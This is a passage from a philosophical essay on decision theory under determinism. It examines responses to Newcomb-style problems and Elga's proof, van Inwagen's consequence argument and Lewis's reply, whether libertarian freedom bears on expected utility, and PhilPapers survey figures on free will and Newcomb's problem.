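Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that this reply leaves too many people without advice. It is also unclear why caring about what determines your choice should stop you from having one. In one of their examples, an agent has three options and each possible state rules out one of them:

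| | State P (rules out A) | State Q (rules out B) | State R (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Whichever state is actual, she still has two options, so even Joyce should accept that she has a decision to make. If she is confident that P is true, A has the highest expected utility on an ordinary causal calculation, because it would give her 100 if P is true. But she can't choose A if P is true, so choosing A can only give her 0. She should obviously choose B or C.

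### Leaving out outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson's own theory, which they call selective causal decision theory, handles cases like this in three steps:

1. Leave out every combination of an act and a state that would break the laws of nature.
2. For each act, take the states that remain and rescale the credences in them so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the act's causal expected utility with the rescaled credences, and choose an act with the highest value.

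In the example with three options, A is left with states Q and R and is worth 0. B is left with P and R, C is left with P and Q, and both are worth 10. For Suzie, the only state left for Bet 1 is the one in which P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. The only state left for Bet 2 is the one in which P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1, and she should take it.

These figures equal the conditional expectations, but Sandgren and Williamson deny that the theory is a form of evidential decision theory. Suzie ignores the $10 because trying to win it would be futile, not because taking Bet 1 would be bad news. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking both boxes and finding the million is unlikely but breaks no law, so every outcome stays in the calculation and the agent takes both boxes.

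The main difficulty is deciding how sure Suzie must be that an outcome would break the laws before she may leave it out. Suppose she is only 99% confident that P, if true, would determine that she takes Bet 2 and, if false, that she takes Bet 1. If she may leave out only outcomes she is certain are impossible, she has to keep all four, and Bet 1 is again ahead by $9. A tiny doubt would then reverse the advice, and few people are completely certain about the laws of nature. A lower threshold, such as 99%, looks arbitrary, although Sandgren and Williamson suggest that it could be vague. They also consider letting her leave out whatever she *knows* would break the laws, but they don't choose between these options.

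The strict version at least has a principled cutoff, between the impossible and the unlikely. But it recommends Bet 1 when the chance of winning is one in a million, and people who find the bet absurd probably still find it absurd at those odds.

### Mixing the two expectations

Kment's theory gives up more of causal decision theory. On this theory, the agent should evaluate an act by asking how things would turn out in possible worlds where she performs it and every fact she can't affect is as it actually is. If determinism is true, there are no such worlds for an act she won't perform. She therefore evaluates each act assuming that it is compatible with those facts.

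If an agent is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, assuming that an act is compatible with those facts amounts to assuming that she will perform it. She then conditions on the act, as an evidential decision theorist would. If she is certain that the facts leave her choice open, the assumption adds no information, and she follows causal decision theory. If she is unsure, the act's value is a weighted average of the two assessments.

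Suzie is certain of determinism, so she takes Bet 2. But if she is right to do so, a determinist should also take one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that causal decision theory is wrong about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and argues that we should restrict the dominance principle anyway.

Even a small credence in determinism can have this effect. Suppose a player is 1% confident that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. Assuming that one-boxing is compatible with those facts excludes the half of that 1% in which they determine two-boxing. The evidential assessment therefore has a weight of 0.005 / 0.995, or about 0.5%, and the same weight applies to two-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate when determinism is true, the expected payoff of one-boxing is about $3,900 higher. Stern's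 simple rule for players who are unsure whether they are intervening gave a similar result.

The theory avoids the sharp jump between certainty and near-certainty, but it requires almost everyone to one-box, since hardly anyone can rule out determinism completely. Two-boxers will probably think that avoiding the jump doesn't justify this result.

### Holding different things fixed in different decisions

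McNamara keeps the causal calculation but argues that we should evaluate its conditionals differently in different decisions. Suppose you decline a bet that a coin will land heads, and it then lands heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had accepted, although this holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after you declined. McNamara thinks that context makes certain questions salient, such as how the coin landed, and that we hold their answers fixed.

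Not every question qualifies. Each possible answer must be causally independent of the agent's choice and compatible with all her options. This gives the following results:

- In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money is in the opaque box. The agent holds the answer fixed and takes both boxes.
- In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true. The scientist holds the answer fixed and endorses D.
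- In Suzie's bet, the question of whether P is true doesn't qualify, because each answer rules out one of her options. She has nothing relevant to hold fixed, and in that case McNamara's calculation gives the conditional expectations. She takes Bet 2.

Newcomb on the past is more complicated, because H by itself is compatible with both acts. The agent can't hold fixed both whether H is true and whether D is true, because H and D together determine what she does. McNamara's solution for a bet with the same structure is to hold neither fixed, which again gives the conditional expectations. By the same reasoning, she should raise her hand. The theory therefore rejects both Elga's two-boxing premise and the assumption that an agent always supposes in the same way.

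A critic could ask why Newcomb's problem doesn't also raise the competing question of whether the predictor is right. If it did, the player would take one box. McNamara answers that this question doesn't qualify, because the player can make the prediction wrong, so the predictor's accuracy isn't independent of what she does. This is a principled difference for an ordinary predictor. But suppose the predictor calculates her choice from the state of the world in 1900 and the laws. The problem is then a version of Newcomb on the past, and the player should take one box. Many two-boxers would find this hard to accept, because they think the predictor's method is irrelevant once the money is in the box.

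### Changing one's credences while deliberating

Fusco rejects a different assumption in Elga's proof, that the agent uses the same credences in both decisions. The agent starts with the same credences in both, but the prizes can influence what she expects to do, which can change her credences about the past before she acts.

Fusco illustrates this with a predictor who left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there tonight, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the agent to go there. Suppose the agent lives in Hoboken and is 75% confident that she will stay. If the predictor is always right, staying has a causal value of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and going has one of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent becomes increasingly confident that she will stay. Fusco would also permit her to set off for Secaucus. Once she is more than 40% confident that she will get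 there, going has the higher causal value, and by the time she arrives she is certain that she made the right choice.

In the same way, an agent who faces the bet on the laws can become confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that H is true. If she faces Newcomb on the past, she can become confident that she will keep her hand down, and therefore that H is probably false. The letters in Elga's table then stand for different numbers in the two decisions, so we can't combine the inequalities.

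If she faces both decisions at once, the prizes add up. Suppose being right about D is worth k, and H and D are both true. Then raising her hand brings M + k and keeping it down brings M + T. Keeping it down is now better in every state only if T is larger than k, so a causal decision theorist isn't committed to keeping it down.

This blocks the proof as Elga states it, but a version of the problem remains within each decision. If the agent in the bet on the laws is now certain that she will raise her hand and 90% confident in D, she must be at least 90% confident in H. When she supposes that she keeps her hand down instead, H and D can't both be true. If she holds her credence in H fixed, the probability of D falls to 0.1 or less, and denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it. To endorse D, she has to hold D fixed and let the past vary.

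In Newcomb on the past, she takes two boxes only if she does the opposite, holding H fixed and letting the laws vary. Suppose she is certain that she will keep her hand down and is still 90% confident in D, so her credence in H is at most 0.1. If she holds D fixed while supposing that she raises her hand, the probability of H rises to at least 0.9, and raising it looks far better when M is much larger than T. Deliberation changes her credences but doesn't explain why she should hold the laws fixed in one decision and the past in the other.

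## What each view of free will implies

Ahmed's bets cause trouble because, if determinism is true, an agent acts differently only in possible worlds where the past or the laws are different. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will, use this to argue that a determined agent never could have acted differently. If they are right, and if having a choice means being able to act in more than one way, then a determined agent has no choice for conditional or interventional expected utility to guide.

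Compatibilists reject the argument. Libertarians accept it and conclude that some of our choices are undetermined. Sceptics about free will think that nobody has it, and many of them accept the argument too.

### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen published the best-known version, called the consequence argument, in 1975. It concerns a judge who could have spared a prisoner by raising his hand, but kept it down. Let B be a complete description of the world at some moment before the judge was born, L a statement of all the laws of nature, and N a complete description of the world at the moment when he kept his hand down. The argument runs:

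1. If determinism is true, B and L together entail N.
2. The judge's raising his hand is incompatible with N.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have made N false.
4. If he could have made N false, and B and L together entail N, he could have made it false that B and L are both true.
5. If he could have made it false that B and L are both true, he could have made L false.
6. He couldn't have made L false.
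7. So if determinism is true, he couldn't have raised his hand.

Step 1 follows from the definition of determinism, and step 2 holds because N includes the judge's lowered hand. Step 4 assumes that nobody can falsify a statement without also falsifying whatever entails it. Step 5 assumes that the past is fixed. The judge could do nothing about the world before his birth, so he could prevent B and L from both being true only by making L false. Step 6 assumes that the laws are fixed.

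Lewis replied in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that "could have made it false" has two meanings. In the strong sense, the judge could have done something that would itself have made the statement false, or would have caused an event that did. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could make a law false in this sense. In the weak sense, the judge could have done something, and the statement would have been false if he had done it, whether or not his act or an event it caused made the statement false.

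On the weak reading, Lewis rejects step 6. If the judge had raised his hand, a small miracle would have occurred just beforehand, so L would have been false. But his act wouldn't have caused the miracle, which would have come first.

On the strong reading, Lewis rejects step 5. Raising his hand would have made it false that B and L are both true, because together they entail that his hand stays down. But a raised hand is compatible with B alone and with L alone, so the act wouldn't have made either of them false.

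The philosopher Helen Beebee objected in 2003 that the miracle might have been the judge's own decision. In that case, deciding to raise his hand would have broken a law, and Lewis agrees that nobody can do that. Lewis can place the miracle slightly earlier, but he then has to explain why it could never be the decision itself. His reply does show that a compatibilist can say, without giving the judge power over the laws, that he was able to raise his hand. But it doesn't establish that he had this ability, because an incompatibilist can insist that nobody is able to do something that would require a miracle.

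### What causal decision theory holds fixed

Causal decision theorists agree with van Inwagen that nobody can affect the distant past or the laws in the strong sense. But when an agent calculates the causal value of an act, she usually also assumes that the facts she holds fixed would be the same whichever act she performed. In other words, she assumes that she couldn't make them false even in the weak sense.

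Lewis thinks this is true of the distant past but not of the laws. His answer to the consequence argument is therefore also what gets him into difficulty over the bet on the laws. Other accounts of what would have happened reject a different step and have trouble with a different bet:

| If the judge had raised his hand | Step that fails in the weak sense | Bets that cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
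| A small miracle would have broken the laws | 6 | Bets on the laws, and Suzie's bet |
| The past would have been different | 5 | Bets on the exact state of the past |
| The past and the laws would both have been the same | 4 | Suzie's bet |

The last row relies on impossible worlds, where B and L can be true and N false.

Van Inwagen also needs an assumption that causal decision theorists don't. He infers that because the judge can't do anything about the past or the laws, the judge can't do anything about what his own hand does. Another version of the argument states the general rule that if nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether it leads to a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that this rule implies that anyone who has no choice about either of two facts has no choice about whether both are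 true.

Their counterexample is a coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. She had no choice about the coin not landing heads, since tossing it wouldn't have guaranteed heads, and the same is true of tails. But she did have a choice about whether it landed neither way, because tossing it would have guaranteed one or the other. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and revised his definition of having no choice.

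Elga's proof has a similar structure to van Inwagen's argument. The agent can't affect whether the world was in a certain state in 1900 or whether a deterministic theory is true, but if she keeps her hand down, it follows that either the world wasn't in that state or the theory is false. A causal decision theorist who accepted van Inwagen's conclusion would have to say that an agent whose actions are determined has only one option, which would leave nothing to calculate. So a causal decision theorist can accept his premises about the past and the laws only if she rejects his inference from them.

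A compatibilist who accepts evidential decision theory avoids these bets because she never holds the past and the laws fixed while varying her act. A libertarian who is certain that her choices are undetermined also avoids many of them, because she gives no credence to the claim that past facts determine what she will do. Compatibilists who accept causal decision theory are therefore the most exposed to these bets. This is a problem for them, but it doesn't show that their two views are inconsistent.

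### Whether interventional expectation requires libertarian freedom

People who reject libertarianism can also use the do-operator, even though deleting the arrows into an act makes the act resemble a libertarian's picture of a free choice. A health official can work out what a smoking ban would achieve without supposing that the ban would have no causes, and the coin toss that assigns patients in a drug trial may be fully determined.

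*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* notes that it is controversial whether the strong libertarian idea of freedom is coherent, let alone whether people have it. A determinist can avoid that controversy and still compare the effects of her options.

Libertarian freedom matters to interventional expected utility only if the agent bases the calculation on a belief that she really is intervening. A determinist can believe this too in most everyday decisions. A Newcomb player can't believe it if her choice has no exogenous input, but if she is a compatibilist, she can still defend two-boxing with the dominance argument.

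### Undetermined choices can still be predictable

Conditional and interventional expected utility can differ even if libertarians are right that nothing determines our free choices, because an undetermined choice can still be evidence about the past. Its chances may depend on the person's character. For example, an honest person may have a 1% chance of stealing an unattended wallet and a dishonest person a 60% chance, even if nothing settles in advance what either will do. A theft would then be strong evidence of dishonesty.

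The same is true in Newcomb's problem. Suppose half of the players have an 80% chance of taking one box and the other half have a 20% chance. The predictor can detect these chances and always predicts the likelier act. Every choice is undetermined, but the predictor is right 80% of the time. For a player who doesn't know which group she belongs to, the conditional expectations are

one box: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

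both boxes: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000.

So a libertarian who maximises conditional expectation takes one box, and one who maximises interventional expectation takes both.

If the player knows that her own chance of one-boxing is 80%, she can be sure that the million is there. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, whether she calculates conditional or interventional expected utility. The two calculations agree because she knows the chance, not because determinism is false.

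The expectations also agree if both options in every free choice between two are equally likely, as Stern's principle of Chance Indifference requires. A predictor who relied on past facts would then be right half the time, just below the 50.05% needed for one-boxing to have the higher conditional expectation. But most libertarians allow that character can make one choice more likely than another without determining which one is made.

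Uncertainty about the chances can create a correlation too. In the unknown-chances example from *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the intervention could be an exercise of libertarian free will and would still be evidence about the good outcome. Libertarian freedom therefore doesn't commit anyone to interventional expected utility, or guarantee that it equals conditional expected utility.

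### Whether Newcomb's player has a genuine choice

Some philosophers conclude that neither one-boxing nor two-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem. Peter Slezak, who defended this "no-box" view in 2006, compares the problem to the liar paradox, in which a sentence states its own falsehood. If the predictor is perfect, the opaque box's contents match the player's choice. To win $1,001,000, she would have to take both boxes while being someone who takes only one. On this view, her attempt to outwit the predictor is really an attempt to choose differently from how she chooses.

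Jeffrey also came to deny that Newcomb's player faces a real decision. In a 2004 book, he compared such problems to M. C. Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to where it began. Each part looks possible, but the parts don't fit together.

Slezak's argument is strongest against someone who hopes to win $1,001,000 from a perfect predictor. It doesn't apply when the predictor is only 99% accurate, because every combination of choice and contents is possible. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree just as much about that version, and even about a predictor who is right 60% of the time, so their dispute can't depend on an impossibility that arises only with perfect prediction.

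It is also unclear why prediction should remove a choice. If determinism is true, a powerful enough calculator could in principle predict everything we do from the past and the laws. Anyone who thinks perfect predictability is incompatible with choice would then have to conclude that determined agents never choose, which is close to denying compatibilism. Jeffrey's version avoids this result because it concerns the player's evidence. Someone choosing a sandwich may be equally predictable, but she has no evidence linking her choice to a prediction.

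Stern describes how a two-boxer could use the "no genuine choice" response for a different purpose. The two-boxer admits that she probably isn't intervening, because she has no reason to think the predictor has failed to understand her. On her view, this means she probably isn't making a genuine choice. But the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, so she sets aside the possibility that she isn't making one and chooses only for the case in which she is intervening. She therefore takes both boxes.

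This reasoning lets her ignore the possibility she considers most likely. Suppose she is 1% confident that she is intervening. In the other 99% of cases, she will still think about the problem, take one or both boxes, and receive whatever they contain. If her thinking helps determine what she takes, it is hard to see why those cases shouldn't count. She could defend two-boxing in them by appealing to dominance, but then she would no longer need to claim that her choice isn't genuine.

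### Deliberating without believing in open alternatives

Van Inwagen claims in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something without believing both that she could do it and that she could refrain. He imagines someone in a room with two doors who knows that one is locked but not which. It seems impossible for her to deliberate about which door to leave by. If van Inwagen is also right that determinism leaves each agent with only one possible act, then a determinist who deliberates has inconsistent beliefs.

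The philosopher Dana Nelkin replied in 2004 that a rational deliberator needn't believe that her options are undetermined. She needs to believe something about the role of her deliberation, which is that it will explain why she takes one option instead of another. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, proposed two conditions in 2008. In simplified form, they are:

- Openness: she isn't certain which option she will take, and no option conflicts, as far as she can tell, with what she regards as settled.
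- Efficacy: she believes that if she judges one of the options to be best, she will normally take it for that reason.

These conditions explain the example of the doors without any reference to determinism. The person in the room can't believe that she will leave by whichever door she judges best, because that door may be locked. A determinist choosing between two unlocked doors can meet both conditions. She thinks the past has already fixed which door she will choose, but she doesn't know which one, and she thinks her deliberation is part of how the past leads to her choice.

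Fernandes uses similar conditions on belief to explain why it is rational for a deliberating agent to regard herself as free to decide either way, even if the laws of nature allow only one decision.

On Pereboom's conditions, Newcomb's player can deliberate even if she is certain that the predictor is perfect, because she doesn't know what she will do and she will take whichever boxes she decides to take. But in the transparent version with a perfect predictor, she can no longer deliberate about two-boxing once she sees the million, because two-boxing conflicts with what she regards as settled. The "no genuine choice" response seems right about that case, but that case is much narrower than the one Slezak and Jeffrey had in mind.

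Neither condition implies that an act is or isn't evidence about the past, so someone who accepts both can maximise either expectation. Even if van Inwagen were right that deliberators must believe their alternatives are open, that belief would be about what is possible, whereas the two expectations differ in the probabilities they use.

### Choice as a deterministic process

A determinist still needs to explain what choosing is, and why an agent should use causal reasoning if physics describes a world without causes. The second difficulty goes back to Bertrand Russell, and Fernandes illustrates it with 26 billiard balls. Given the positions and velocities of all the balls at one time, the laws of mechanics can be used to calculate their positions and velocities at any other time, earlier or later. The laws don't identify one ball's motion as the cause of another's. Knowing the motion of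 one ball isn't even enough to calculate the next position of the ball it hits, because any of the others might get in the way.

Causes appear in a coarser description of the world, which separates an agent from her surroundings and omits most of the detail. In that description, an intervention can represent an influence on part of the world from outside that part, so it needn't come from outside the universe or break any law of nature.

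Choosing can then be a deterministic process. The agent works out what would happen if she did each of two acts, then does the one whose result she prefers. Given her preferences and circumstances, the rejected act could not have occurred, but she still had to consider it to make the comparison. A chess program does the same when it examines thirty legal moves and plays one. The comparison matters even though the process is deterministic, because it determines which move the program plays.

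This process could have evolved. The simplest animals might have a fixed response to each situation, and natural selection would favour the more successful responses. Fixed responses become impractical as the number of situations grows. An animal that had to distinguish 20 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need a separate response for each of 1,048,576 combinations. An animal that instead predicted the results of several acts and picked the best would need to store far less and could handle new situations.

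Natural selection would often favour procedures that predict what acts cause over procedures that predict what acts are signs of. Suppose the utilities in the smoking-lesion problem measure reproductive success, and a mutation leads its bearers to smoke while everyone else abstains. If the mutation is unrelated to the lesion, 20% of each group has the lesion, so the smokers average −4 and the abstainers −14. These averages equal the interventional expectations because the mutation, like random assignment in a drug trial, changes the act without changing how common the lesion is.

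That reasoning doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem. If a reliable predictor examines the procedure each player inherited, selection would favour the one-boxers, because the inherited difference affects the prediction as well as the act. Causal reasoning therefore has an evolutionary advantage only where an agent's way of choosing affects her environment solely through her acts. This condition may not hold for animals that can read one another's intentions.

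Evolution also explains only which procedures become common, and a common procedure need not be rational. But the account does show how an agent whose choices are determined can benefit from supposing that she does something she won't do. Compatibilists can call this process free choice. Sceptics can accept every detail and still deny that it makes anyone deserve praise or blame, while libertarians will say that it lacks the kind of control that matters most. None of them has to change the calculation, since a deterministic process can compute either conditional or interventional expected utility.

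### How philosophers divide

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* report what 1,785 professional philosophers believed in 2020. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each view, leaving out anyone who skipped the question or didn't know the topic well enough:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Free will (1,758 philosophers) | Compatibilism | 59.2% |
| | Libertarianism | 18.8% |
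| | No free will | 11.2% |
| Newcomb's problem (1,071 philosophers) | Two boxes | 39.0% |
| | One box | 31.2% |

Some of the remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. Newcomb's problem is much less familiar, since 714 philosophers skipped it and only 27 skipped the question about free will. Opinion about free will has changed little since 2009. In a comparison designed to match that year's survey, PhilPapers' *Free will* shows compatibilism rising from 59.1% to 62.8%, libertarianism falling from 13.7% to 12.8%, and denial of free will falling from 12.2% to 10.0%.

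Many two-boxers aren't libertarians. About 418 respondents favoured two boxes and about 331 favoured libertarianism, so at least about 87 two-boxers didn't favour it. If the philosophers who answered the Newcomb question were typical in their views about free will, more than half of the two-boxers didn't favour libertarianism.

PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* for the 2009 survey lists pairs of answers with correlations down to 0.1, except for some omitted as redundant or trivial. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Seven of the listed pairs involve Newcomb's problem, and none of those involves free will, so any correlation between the two questions was probably weak.

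Libertarians and one-boxers were both more likely than average to think that the mind isn't purely physical (correlations of 0.386 for libertarianism and 0.139 for one-boxing) and to accept the A-theory of time, on which the present is objectively special (0.271 and 0.141). This is at most a hint that libertarians may be slightly more inclined to take one box, because two answers can each be weakly correlated with a third without being correlated with each other. If two-boxing depended on belief in libertarian freedom, we would expect the opposite tendency.
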